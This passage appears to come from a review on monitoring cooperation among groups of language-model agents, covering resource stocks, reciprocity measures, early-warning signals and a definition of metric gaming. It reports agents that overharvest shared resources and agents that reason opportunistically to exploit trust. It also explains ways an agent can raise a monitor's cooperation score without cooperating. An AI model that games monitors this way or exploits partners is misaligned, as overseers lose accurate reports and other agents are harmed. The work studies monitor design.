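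The timing matters most for a monitor. In the condition with the slowest regrowth, the average reserve fell below M between rounds 5 and 7. The reserve first ran empty around round 14 with Grok, 17 with Gemini and 20 with GPT, and it was effectively empty at some point in 29 of the 30 runs. Yet 93% to 99% of the electricity that households drew from the public grid as a last resort came in the second half of the run. Someone who watched only whether households were getting power would have noticed little wrong for 12 rounds.

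The early excess was also small in some cases. Over those 12 rounds, the GPT agents asked for only 1.04 times the most the reserve could replace. But once the reserve falls below M, it replaces less each round, so a constant demand becomes steadily harder to meet.

A falling stock doesn't show why the agents are taking too much. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list limited planning, a poor understanding of regrowth and a failure to coordinate as possible causes, but their experiment can't distinguish between them. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's average gap from 0.46 to 0.10 but didn't significantly change the gap for the other two models.

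*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of 4 to 256 agents that share a resource. Three models wrote strategies for either a selfish or a public-spirited user and translated them into code, which then played for 20 rounds. In each round, an agent takes either a restrained share of the stock or twice as much. If every agent takes the restrained share, the stock stays full.

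The researchers also simulated 512 users who copied the model and attitude of others with higher payoffs. After 2,000 generations, groups of 4 reached 91% on a welfare scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%). Groups of 64 reached 15%, and only 19% of users still chose public-spirited strategies.

Willis and colleagues report welfare for this game but not the state of the resource, and welfare can be higher when the resource is depleted. By the game's equations, a group earns the highest possible total reward, a score of 100%, if everyone shows restraint for 19 rounds and then strips the stock in the last. A group that shows restraint to the end and leaves the stock full scores about 95%. Stripping the stock wastes nothing if the game really ends there, but if the 20 rounds are only the period under review, the group with the higher score has destroyed its future income.

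The stock is also more sensitive than the harvest to a few defectors. If one agent in ten always takes the double share, the equations predict that the stock will settle at about 86% of capacity, while the total harvest will fall by only 5%. If a third or more of the agents do this, the stock gradually shrinks to nothing, although everyone can keep harvesting a little for many rounds.

### Which indicator is hardest to satisfy without restraint?

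The remaining stock, measured after the last harvest, is the hardest of these indicators to keep high while overharvesting. In the GovSim table, it is the only one that clearly separates the steady group from both those in slow decline and the one that strips the lake at the end. Checking it regularly also reveals a decline before the resource is gone.

A stock can stay high even when agents aren't restraining themselves. The models that drained the energy reserve under scarcity had looked responsible under abundance, when they could take what they needed without depleting it. A stock can also stay high because agents have been excluded, starved or expelled. A monitor therefore needs to measure how many agents still use the resource and whether their demand would exceed regrowth without restraint.

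Some stocks are much harder to measure than others. In a simulation, measuring the stock takes no extra work because the program already tracks it. The operator of a battery can read its charge from a meter. A fishery has to survey fish underwater, whereas the catch is counted anyway when boats land it. This helps explain why some fisheries relied on catch figures, which stayed high as stocks fell.

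Calculating the reserve gap also requires knowing M as well as the stock, and M depends on the resource's capacity and how it regrows. If a monitor estimates the capacity at 60 when it is 80, it will set M at 30 instead of 40. A stock of 32 will then look healthy even though it is 20% below the correct M.

In the energy commons, agents can also lower M, the sustaining level, because heavy use wears out the shared storage and reduces its capacity. In the scarcest condition, Grok's groups lost an average of 7.2 of the original 60 kWh of capacity, which lowers M from 30 to 26.4 kWh. A reserve of 24 kWh would then be 9% short instead of 20%, and would look healthier only because the storage was damaged. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore always read the reserve gap alongside the loss of capacity.

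## What do reciprocity indicators show, and why can full cooperation hide their decline?

Reciprocity indicators measure how agents react when another agent defects. Of the four families, they come closest to showing whether cooperation would survive a defection. A full lake and an evenly shared catch don't show this, because both can occur whether or not any fisher would react to a cheat. But a monitor can calculate reciprocity indicators only if someone sometimes defects, so it can't calculate them for a group that cooperates fully.

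### Slopes, differences and counts

When agents choose how much to contribute, a monitor can measure reciprocity as a slope. In the running example, let a(t) be one agent's contribution in round t, and m(t − 1) the average contribution of the other four in the round before. Then

slope = covariance of a(t) and m(t − 1) / variance of m(t − 1).

An agent's reciprocity slope is roughly how much more it gives when the others gave one unit more on average in the previous round. An agent that copies the others' average has a slope of 1. An agent that ignores them has a slope of 0, whether it always gives 10 or always gives nothing, so the slope means little without the level of contributions. A slope can also arise by coincidence. If all five agents cut their contributions by one unit per round, each for its own reasons, every slope is 1 even though no agent is responding to the others.

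When agents can only cooperate or defect, the equivalent measure is p − q, where p is the chance that an agent cooperates after its partner cooperated and q is the chance that it cooperates after its partner defected. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes a class of strategies by these two numbers and the chance of cooperating in the first round. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move, has p = 1 and q = 0, so it scores 1. Unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors both score 0.

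An agent's next move may also depend on its own last move. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) calls this influence persistence and separates it from reciprocity. Persistence was stronger than reciprocity in all five language models the paper covers, though only modestly for Claude, and Qwen's reciprocity was negative. An agent that mostly repeats itself will keep cooperating in a cooperative group while largely ignoring its partners.

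However, an agent can score 0 without being easy to exploit. The strategy "win-stay, lose-shift" repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. Averaged over its own previous moves, it cooperates equally often after a partner's cooperation and after a partner's defection, so it scores 0. But a permanent defector can exploit it only every other round.

A third kind of measure counts recent defections. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used one in Coins, a game in which two players collect coins of two colours. Any coin is worth 1 to the player that takes it, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs the other player 2. An agent's "niceness" at step t is

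N = sum over all steps i up to t of λ^(t − i) × nᵢ,

where nᵢ is −1 if the agent took one of the other player's coins at step i and 0 otherwise. Because λ is below 1, old defections fade. With λ at 0.9, a defection ten steps ago counts for about a third of a new one. A second version needs no hand-written definition of defection. It learns to estimate how much each action changes the other agent's expected future reward, although it works only where both agents face the same kind of situation.

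Niceness describes one agent's recent conduct, and reciprocity is the extent to which one agent's niceness follows another's. Eccles and colleagues trained some agents, called imitators, to match the niceness of a selfish learner by penalizing them in proportion to the squared gap between their niceness and the learner's. The imitators then responded to the learner's defections by defecting themselves, and the learner became more cooperative, both in Coins and in five-player versions of Cleanup and Harvest. When the researchers continued training the learner without imitators, it returned to free riding.

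### When there is nothing to respond to

Suppose all five agents in the running example contribute 10 in every round. The others' average never varies, so the slope is zero divided by zero. In a two-player game with full cooperation, p is 1 for everyone and there are no observations from which to estimate q. Niceness is 0 for everyone. A reciprocator, an unconditional cooperator and an agent that repeats its last move all produce the same record.

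Accidental defections give a monitor a little evidence of how agents respond to defection, but the more reliably a group cooperates, the less of this evidence there is. If an agent's partners defect by accident in 1% of rounds, the monitor sees ten responses to a defection in 1,000 rounds. If the agent's true q is 0.5, an estimate from ten responses has a standard error of about 0.16, so it could easily come out at 0.3 or 0.7. With one accident in 1,000 rounds, the monitor sees only one response.

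A monitor can ask agents how they would respond to a defection instead of planting one. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) showed models each possible outcome of the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma 50 times and recorded their next moves. Each player scored 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 5 and its partner 0. All the models, since replaced by newer ones, always cooperated after mutual cooperation. The table shows how four of them responded to defection. The last column is calculated from the other two and shows what a permanent defector would score per round against each model in a very long game.

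| Model | Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after mutual defection | Defector's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 42% | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 56% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 3.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4 always retaliated against defection, but for only one round. A permanent defector would therefore alternate between payoffs of 5 and 1, averaging 3, the same as it would get by cooperating. If the game has any chance of ending, defection yields more because the 5 comes first. This is why Pal and colleagues found that Claude's strategy was an equilibrium only in a game that never ends.

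None of this was visible in actual play. When the models played one another and knew only that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. Hypothetical questions have a weakness too, because the answers depend on the wording. After the researchers added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defected almost all the time.

Testing agents against scripted partners avoids the need for hypothetical questions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes games against 13 fixed strategies, among them permanent defection and tit-for-tat, so that every model faces the same behaviour. A monitor can also read what agents write while they decide. In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a language model score the reasoning and messages of agents in 24 games, because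 an agent may cooperate for several rounds only to exploit its partner's trust later. They report cooperative behaviour combined with opportunistic reasoning. This method works only to the extent that the written reasoning reflects what drives the decision.

### How many reciprocators are enough?

When the share of reciprocators in a group falls below a certain level, agents can gain by defecting. Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises its partner's by a larger amount b. Agents meet in random pairs, and after each round a pair plays again with probability δ. A share x of the population plays tit-for-tat and the rest always cooperate. Everyone then cooperates, and each agent's expected total payoff is (b − c)/(1 − δ).

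Now add one agent that always defects. Against an unconditional cooperator it gets b in every round, for an expected total of b/(1 − δ). Against a tit-for-tat player it gets b once and then nothing. Its average over both kinds of partner is

xb + (1 − x)b/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ turns them into payoffs per round. The defector does better than the cooperators if

b(1 − δx) > b − c, which means x < c/(δb).

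With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the threshold is 1/2.7, or about 0.37. The table shows what happens above and below it.

| Share of reciprocators | Cooperation rate before the defector arrives | Cooperator's payoff per round | Defector's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 100% | 2 | 1.38 |
| 40% | 100% | 2 | 1.92 |
| 30% | 100% | 2 | 2.19 |
| 0% | 100% | 2 | 3.00 |

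The same threshold applies to p − q. An agent that cooperates now gives up c and raises its chance of receiving b in the next round by p − q, where p and q are averages over its possible partners. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if δb(p − q) is at least c. In a mix of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators, the average of p − q is x. This makes p − q the right number to monitor, but it can't be measured while every agent cooperates.

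The threshold rises when cooperation is less productive or the future is less certain. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, b is 2, c is 1 and δ is 0.8, so at least 62.5% of the population would have to be reciprocators.

In the running example, each agent faces four others at once. Suppose some of them follow grim trigger and the rest always give 10. An agent that stops contributing gets 30 in the first round, and in each later round it gets 5 less for each agent that retaliates.

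| Grim-trigger agents among the other four | Defector's payoff in later rounds | Contributing pays if δ is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 15 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 20 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 25 | never |
| 0 | 30 | never |

One reciprocator isn't enough at any δ, because its retaliation only brings the defector back down to the 25 it would have earned by contributing, and the defector keeps its gain from the first round. Until somebody defects, the group total is 125 in every row.

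Both calculations assume that nobody defects by mistake. The first also assumes that the defector is so rare that it doesn't affect what the others earn. Mistakes hurt reciprocators in particular, since one accidental defection can make two tit-for-tat players retaliate against each other. Once defectors become common, unconditional cooperators suffer more than reciprocators, because defectors exploit them in every round rather than once.

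### Why reciprocity can decline unnoticed

As long as everyone cooperates, reciprocators earn no more than unconditional cooperators. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) explain in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that unconditional cooperation can therefore spread by chance if agents copy strategies in proportion to their success, a process known as neutral drift. If one of 20 tit-for-tat players switches to unconditional cooperation, that strategy has a one in 20 chance of eventually taking over, if no other strategies appear.

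Reciprocity may also lower an agent's payoff, since the agent has to watch its partner and interpret what it did. Even a small reduction gives unconditional cooperators a slight advantage, and the population moves steadily towards them instead of drifting. In the model of Toupo and colleagues, defectors then take over and cooperation dies out unless new strategies keep appearing. This vigilance is wasted in every round in which nobody defects, so an operator that wanted to cut an agent's running costs might well remove it.

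*Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, a 2005 analysis, found that finite populations moved from permanent defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. Reciprocity based on reputation has a similar weakness. In *Der Gute, der Böse und der Diskriminator*, Sigmund and Brandt write that indiscriminate helpers can invade a population of agents that help selectively, even though defectors can't.

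García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, simulated a population of 20 with the same benefit and cost as in the example above. The population spent significant time in mixtures of tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation, where everyone cooperates. Defectors could easily invade these mixtures once there were enough unconditional cooperators, but the cooperation rate would not have changed until the invasion began.

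More sophisticated agents would have the same problem. García and van Veelen report that every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however complex its strategies, has a neutral variant that can spread and make it possible for another strategy to invade. They argue that the level of cooperation depends more on how agents come to try new strategies than on how sophisticated the strategies are.

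These models predict recurring collapses, not necessarily a permanent one. Toupo and colleagues report that populations in the 2005 analysis spent nearly all their time close to tit-for-tat. They also found that a steady trickle of new strategies could sustain cycles in which cooperation remained substantial. However, García and Traulsen warn that models with only these three strategies overestimate cooperation, because two of the three are cooperative.

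It is less clear how far this applies to language models, since developers and users change them by retraining, replacing or instructing them differently. But the conditions for drift are present. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language models mostly played tit-for-tat or cooperated unconditionally, and their cooperation rates hardly depended on the chance of another round. Tewolde and colleagues simulated users who switch to whichever of six models earns more. Under repeated play with fixed partners, the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99, where 1 is full cooperation. But the simulation added no new kinds of agent, so this score doesn't show whether the final population could have resisted one.

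### Counterfeit reciprocity

An agent can also score well on reciprocity without giving back as much as it receives. In the running example, suppose a monitor records only whether each agent contributed. An agent that gives 1 when the others give 10, and nothing when they give nothing, has p = 1 and q = 0, the same as tit-for-tat. When the others give 10, it earns 29.5 per round and the other four earn 20.5 each.

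This agent can be detected by its low slope, because its contribution rises by only 0.1 for each unit the others add. But an agent can also game the slope by always giving 5 less than the others' average, which produces a slope of 1 as long as that average stays between 5 and 10. When the others give 10, it gives 5 and earns 27.5, while each of them earns 22.5. A monitor therefore has to check how much the agent gives when the others cooperate fully, as well as how steeply it responds.

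Indicators that count favours can be gamed in a similar way. If one agent does a favour worth 30 and its partner returns ten favours worth 1 each, the partner looks ten times as generous although it still owes 20. Defections can also match in number but differ in value, for example if one agent defects when little is at stake and the other waits until a lot is. The hand-written version of niceness would score these two agents the same if their defections were equally recent. The learned version should score them differently, because it weighs each action by its effect on the other agent. People have exploited the same gaps in the reciprocity rules of file-sharing networks and online marketplaces.

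Cliques are harder to detect. Suppose ten agents form two cliques of five, and each agent has 90% of its encounters within its own clique. Everyone always cooperates with members and always defects against outsiders. Pooling all encounters gives a cooperation rate of 90%, with p = 1 and q = 0, which is a perfect reciprocity score. Yet no agent is responding to anyone's behaviour. A member who started defecting could exploit the rest of its clique indefinitely, and an outsider who cooperated would still be met with defection. If the monitor analyses encounters within a clique separately, it finds full cooperation and again cannot estimate q.

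*The rise and fall of cooperation through reputation and group polarization* describes a simulation in which such divisions caused cooperation to collapse. During periods of high cooperation, most agents took their cue from their friends. A minority were "Heider agents", named after the psychologist who theorized that people try to keep their likes and dislikes consistent. These agents eventually spread and split the population into hostile camps, which allowed defectors to invade.

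### What happens when partners change

Reciprocity between fixed partners may not carry over to strangers. When partners change every round, a defector's next partner is someone it hasn't harmed, so retaliation requires the new partner to know about the defection and act on it. If new partners learn of a defection with probability v, the threshold share of reciprocators rises from c/(δb) to c/(δbv). With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.37 if all new partners learn of the defection and 0.74 if only half do.

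In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, the models cooperated much less when their partners changed, even though they could see each new partner's last three rounds. The average score across four games fell from 0.59 with a fixed partner to 0.32 with changing ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs imply that the models cooperated in about 77% of moves with a fixed partner and 41% with changing ones.

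The models still punished defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a changing partner that had defected in its last round. But they didn't reward cooperation. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Hence q was low, as it should be, but p was low too. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the threshold for p − q is 0.625, a q between 0 and 0.2 would require a p between about 0.63 and 0.83 to make cooperation worthwhile, if partners reacted only to the last round. Reciprocity appeared occasionally as an explanation in the models' reasoning with fixed partners, but never with changing ones.

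Part of the difficulty is that a record of moves alone doesn't distinguish a free rider from an agent that defected to punish one. Tewolde and colleagues call unconditional cooperators second-order free riders, because they leave it to others to punish defectors. To identify these free riders, an agent needs to know whom its partner met in earlier rounds and how those agents had behaved. Providing this information lowered the score further in the experiment, to 0.23, although in theory it lets reputation sustain cooperation. When partners changed, a higher chance of another round also went with lower payoffs, although it should favour cooperation.

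Smaller models showed nearly the opposite pattern in another experiment. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) told five small open models that their opponents would change between rounds. Several cooperated more than 80% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for people in comparable games. A monitor based on the cooperation rate would rate these models far above both the people and the larger models that Tewolde and colleagues tested. But the opponents had no memory and could not have responded to a defection, so the models' cooperation is weak evidence about whether they would withdraw it from a defector.

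## Do the indicators agree, and which one moves first?

Perolat and colleagues recorded four indicators while a group of agents learned their apple game from scratch, and at times the indicators moved in opposite directions. This matters to anyone who tracks several indicators and expects them to fall together when cooperation fails, or at least one to fall early enough to serve as a warning.

### Three phases of learning

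The researchers tracked total welfare (U), equality (E), the average time of harvest (S) and peace (P), which is the average number of agents in play. An agent hit by another's beam sits out for 25 steps, so with twelve agents, a P of 9 means three are out on average. The paper divides training into three phases.

| Phase | Training episodes | Welfare (U) | Sustainability (S) | Peace (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
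| Naivety | 0 to about 900 | Near its maximum | Falls steadily | Rises |
| Tragedy | About 900 to 1,500 | Falls to less than half its starting level | Drops sharply | Little fighting yet |
| Maturity | From about 1,500 | Recovers to slightly above its starting level | Recovers to slightly above its starting level | Falls steadily |

S fell in the first phase because the agents stopped moving at random and learned to head for the densest patches. They also learned that hitting one another brought no benefit and stopped, which raised P. Once they were clearing the map of apples, scarcity made fighting worthwhile, because an agent that knocked out a rival could take the apples the rival would have taken. The agents then learned to fight even when apples were more abundant.

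S was therefore the first indicator to fall, hundreds of episodes before welfare did. But someone monitoring S could easily have dismissed the decline, since S also falls when agents get quicker at finding apples. Peace was misleading as a warning, because it rose before the collapse and fell during the recovery. Perolat and colleagues also plot equality, but don't use it to distinguish the phases.

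Welfare was equally high in the first and third phases, but it reflected inexperience in the first and conflict in the third. A control run without the beam supports this interpretation, since agents often used up the apples before the episode ended and S finished considerably lower.

The recovery could also last without cooperation. In a related experiment, Perolat and colleagues compared agents that used the beam with agents that didn't. After 3,000 episodes, an agent got a higher return by using the beam no matter how many others did, so everyone fighting was an equilibrium. The average return would have been highest if seven agents had refrained. A monitor could therefore have correctly judged the group's welfare to be stable but mistakenly attributed that to cooperation.

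### Why welfare can be highest before a collapse

Harvesting too much raises welfare until the resource runs short. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) measures efficiency as the harvest divided by the largest sustainable harvest, so a value above 1 indicates overharvesting. The GovSim lake can supply 50 tons of fish a month indefinitely. If the fishers take 60 tons a month while they can, the stock at the start of the first four months is 100, 80, 40 and 0 tons. Efficiency is 1.2 in the first two months, 0.8 in the third, when they catch the last 40 tons, and 0 after that. In the second month, efficiency is still at its peak, although the stock has already fallen by a fifth.

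High welfare can also accompany fragility when no resource is running out. *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks* (Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues, 2011) simulated 100 agents in a network. A cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to benefit each of its neighbours, and a defector gives up nothing. At every step, a randomly chosen agent leaves and a newcomer copies the strategy of an existing agent, usually a successful one. The newcomer also links to each of that agent's neighbours with probability q.

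When q is low, cooperators live in small, separate clusters. Defectors can't spread far, but the group is poor because it has few links. Raising q adds links between cooperators. Each link increases the group's total payoff but also gives a future defector another agent to exploit. With benefits three times as large as costs, the group switched between full cooperation and full defection about a hundredth as often at a q of 0.6 as at 0.75, but it was also much less prosperous. Long-run prosperity peaked close to the value of q at which the group switched most often.

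The number of links is no better as a warning, because when defectors invaded, the network broke up only after they had taken over. The same average number of links could also occur with three different combinations of cooperation and prosperity.

### Critical slowing down

Since averages can look healthy in a fragile group, some researchers study how the group responds to small disturbances. As a system approaches a tipping point, the forces that return it to normal get weaker, so it recovers more slowly. Researchers call this critical slowing down.

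Suppose the average contribution in a group dips below its usual level, and a fraction a of the dip remains after one round. The dip then halves every ln 2 / (−ln a) rounds. That is one round if a is 0.5, about seven if it is 0.9, and 69 if it is 0.99. If a fresh random shock of variance 1 arrives each round, the shocks pile up, and the variance of contributions settles at

1 / (1 − a²),

or 1.3, 5.3 and 50 for the same three values. The correlation between the deviation in one round and in the next, known as lag-1 autocorrelation, is a itself. A monitor can therefore look for larger swings, and for successive rounds that increasingly resemble each other, without disturbing the group.

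*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes the standard detector, which calculates both quantities over a moving window and raises an alarm if they trend upwards strongly enough. The detector can raise false alarms in systems where a disturbance grows for a while before it fades. If this tendency gets stronger, both quantities can rise even though the system is no closer to tipping.

### One cheater, 20,000 times

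*Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks* (Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues, 2016) tested warning signs in a version of the network model above. Each simulation ran a network of 100 cooperators for 1,000 steps, added a single cheater, and continued until cheating had either died out or taken over. The paper used 20,000 simulations for each value of q, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02. As q rose, cooperation withstood the cheater over a wide range and then failed abruptly. After cooperation collapsed, a single cooperator could not reliably restore it.

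The researchers recorded four indicators during each trial:

- the return rate, which is 1 divided by the number of steps until cheating died out
- the largest number of cheaters at any point
- the ratio of links between cooperators to links between a cooperator and a cheater
- the average number of links per agent, or average degree.

As the collapse approached, the return rate and the link ratio fell, while the other two indicators rose. A falling return rate is expected under critical slowing down.

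The usefulness of these signs depended on the strength of selection, which is how much an agent's payoff affects its chance of being copied. That chance is proportional to (1 + δ) raised to the power of the payoff. If one agent earns 20 more than another, newcomers are 1.1 times as likely to copy it as the other under weak selection (δ = 0.005) and 6.7 times as likely under strong selection (δ = 0.1).

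Under strong selection, all four indicators changed earlier and gave more accurate warnings. Under weak selection, they were unreliable unless the data extended almost to the point of collapse. The link ratio was generally the most accurate, and the average degree was often misleading. Cavaliere and colleagues explain that cheaters gain little under weak selection, so cooperation persists until q is very high and its fragility shows only shortly before the collapse. Chance also matters more under weak selection. With no selection, one cheater among 100 agents would take over in one trial in 100, regardless of the indicators. The average degree is also misleading because it rises steadily with q, while cooperation under weak selection at first becomes slightly safer.

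These results probably overstate how well two of the indicators predict collapse. When cheaters took over, the researchers set the return rate to 0 and the largest number of cheaters to 100. Close to the threshold, both indicators therefore partly reflect collapses that have already happened.

More elaborate methods have not solved this problem. Yang, Cavaliere and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Evolutionary Graph Theory*, trained five kinds of neural network to predict whether cooperation would recover after 10 of 100 simulated agents switched to cheating. The inputs were the numbers of cooperators, cheaters and links of each type. Under strong selection, predictions based on the first 30 to 100 steps were right only about 60% of the time, and those based on 500 or 1,000 steps were more accurate. One agent updates its strategy per step, so 100 steps give each agent about one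 chance to change.

Under weak selection, the trained networks had high accuracy mainly because collapses were rare. They were poor at identifying the runs that collapsed. If cooperation recovers in 95% of runs, a program that always predicts recovery is 95% accurate but misses every collapse.

### Collapses without a gradual approach

Critical slowing down is a useful warning only if the group becomes fragile gradually. *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks* (Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross, 2015) describes systems that withstand most disturbances but are vulnerable to one rare kind, like a population with no immunity that stays healthy until a new disease arrives. In one of its examples, agents play a mild dilemma with their neighbours, copy successful strategies and change their links. The group reaches almost full cooperation, but large outbreaks of defection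 then interrupt it.

A chance event sets off such an outbreak, so nothing measured long beforehand can predict it, and a monitor can at best detect it early. Kuehn and colleagues point out that the distance from the original state grows exponentially at first, so its logarithm rises in a straight line. If one agent in 10,000 defects and the number of defectors doubles every round, there are 128 after seven rounds, and the cooperation rate is still 98.7%. Seven more doublings would convert everyone. The logarithm of the number of defectors would have risen at the same pace from the start.

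Similarly, a population of reciprocators that has drifted towards unconditional cooperation can remain fully cooperative for a long time, with no fluctuations to analyse, until a defector appears.

### Tests on language-model agents

Few studies have tested these warning signs on learning agents or language models. The most direct test is by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*. They simulated a community of GPT-4o agents that work in factories, exchange gifts, attack one another and die if they run out of resources. In some runs, they instructed about half the agents to reject a particular value, such as benevolence.

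The researchers estimated each community's safety margin, the gap between its stable population and the size below which it tends to die out. They also calculated the lag-1 autocorrelation of the population, using only runs that had not collapsed. The last column of the table gives the recovery time implied by the autocorrelation, assuming disturbances fade at a constant rate.

| Value that half the agents reject | Safety margin (residents) | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Days for a disturbance to halve |
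|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 | 46 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 99 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 63 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 16 |

Autocorrelation ranks the four communities in the order that theory predicts, and the one with the smallest margin recovers most slowly. This is encouraging, but the study covers only four communities and compares them with one another instead of following one as it deteriorates. It also measures population, not cooperation. No published test seems to have followed a group of language-model agents towards a collapse of cooperation and predicted the collapse from rising variance or autocorrelation.

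Zhang and colleagues also found a similar link between prosperity and fragility. Telling agents to value benevolence made the community more stable but lowered output per resident from 1.3 to 1.2. Telling them to value power raised output but reduced cooperation and communication.

Language models may often vary too little for such signals to work. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) reports donation games in which agents gave almost unanimously in every round but the last. Giving changed little across twelve versions of the instructions, some with different costs and benefits. If contributions never vary, their variance is zero and their autocorrelation is undefined. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), no model stopped contributing altogether, even when scripted partners made every contribution a loss, and two kept contributing after the outcome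 was settled. A steady contribution rate from such agents is poor evidence of how close the group is to a tipping point.

Cooperation among language models may not break down gradually. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, people often cooperate for a while and then defect, and they defect earlier as cooperation unravels, so the round of the first defection is a useful sign. *SODE* (2026) found this sign less clear in groups of language models, where some agents switched back and forth or defected early at random. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which agents often defected permanently after a single betrayal. Such agents have no recovery time that could gradually lengthen.

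Trust among language models sometimes recovers after failures, at a speed that depends on their pattern. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, studied a game in which checking a teammate's answer costs a coin and relying on a wrong one can be fatal. Claude Opus 4.6 made 4.9 checks per game when it had no memory of earlier games, 1.3 when it remembered a partner that had always been reliable, and 2.1 when the partner had failed once, in the first game. Trust took longer to recover than to form. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the partner after two failures in a row, compared with 24% when the two failures were far apart.

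A monitor that compares recovery times therefore has to use the same pattern of disturbances each time. But the agents in Chen's game share a goal, so the results don't show how they would respond to a teammate that gained by letting them down.

### The indicators side by side

In the table below, entries in italics are based on reasoning, and the others are based on at least one experiment or simulation. The second column gives definitions.

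| Indicator | What it measures | What it misses | Does it lead or lag a collapse? | Cheapest way to raise it without cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | How much agents earn in total | Who contributes, and why earnings are high | Lags: in the apple game it stayed near its maximum until the tragedy began | *Use up the shared resource* |
| Equality | How evenly agents earn | Whether anyone contributes | *Falls with the first defections, then rises as the remaining agents defect* | *Have everyone stop contributing* |
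| Sustainability | When rewards arrive, or how much of the resource is left | Why the resource lasts | Leads: both S and the stock can fall well before welfare does | *For S, harvest late*; for the stock, drive other agents away |
| Reciprocity | How agents respond to defection | How agents would respond, as long as nobody defects | Leads in simulated populations, where it declines before defectors invade | *Return large favours with small ones* |
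| Recovery after a perturbation | How quickly and fully a group recovers from a disturbance | *How the group would handle other kinds of disturbance* | Leads in simulated networks, but weakly when selection is weak | *Tolerate the defector, so that output hardly drops* |

A fall in one of these indicators isn't always a bad sign. When Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues let language-model agents communicate in experiments with an overharvesting bot, the agents became more resilient and more apples and trees remained, but equality fell slightly. The researchers think this was probably because the agents were restricting the bot's access to apples. Their resilience score combines four indicators, including equality, with a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the worst. If three indicators are 1 and the fourth is 0.25, the score is 0.57, compared with an ordinary average of 0.81. The harmonic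 mean prevents good readings from hiding a bad one, but it also penalises a group whose equality falls because it is shutting out a free rider.

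## What exactly counts as gaming a cooperation metric?

A group can raise its equality score by having everyone stop contributing, and it can raise its average harvest time by waiting until the end to harvest. Whether such a change is gaming depends on how it affects what the monitor cares about. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) offers a definition precise enough to apply case by case.

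### The definition

In federated learning, several organisations jointly train a model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each organisation trains it on its own data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates. The server can't observe the training. It calculates a score M on a set of tests and rewards or penalises the organisations accordingly. True welfare W is how well the model works where people will use it.

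Kim and colleagues consider what happens when one participant changes its behaviour and everyone else's stays fixed. They call the change metric gaming if M rises and W doesn't, and "strongly" gaming if M rises and W falls.

Whether an action counts as gaming doesn't depend on intent. When only two agents in the running example contribute and one of them stops, equality rises from 0.85 to 0.88 while the group total falls from 80 to 65. If the monitor tracks equality, stopping is strong gaming, even if the agent only wanted to keep its endowment and didn't know about the metric.

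Suppose an agent has ten units of effort to divide between visible contributions v, which the monitor counts, and hidden upkeep h, such as maintaining shared equipment. Each is useless without the other, so welfare is v × h.

| Visible contributions (the metric) | Hidden upkeep | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Going from 3 visible units to 5 is a real improvement because the metric and welfare both rise, but going from 5 to 10 is gaming because the metric rises while welfare falls. In both cases, the agent moves effort from upkeep to contributions and the monitor records a rising count. Gaming does little damage at first, since the step from 5 to 6 raises the metric by 20% and lowers welfare by only 4%.

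A metric can also be wrong without anyone gaming it. If a monitor measures cooperation by equality, a group in which nobody has ever contributed gets a perfect score, even though no agent has changed its behaviour to raise it. A better metric would fix this error but may not prevent gaming, because the agents can respond to the new metric too.

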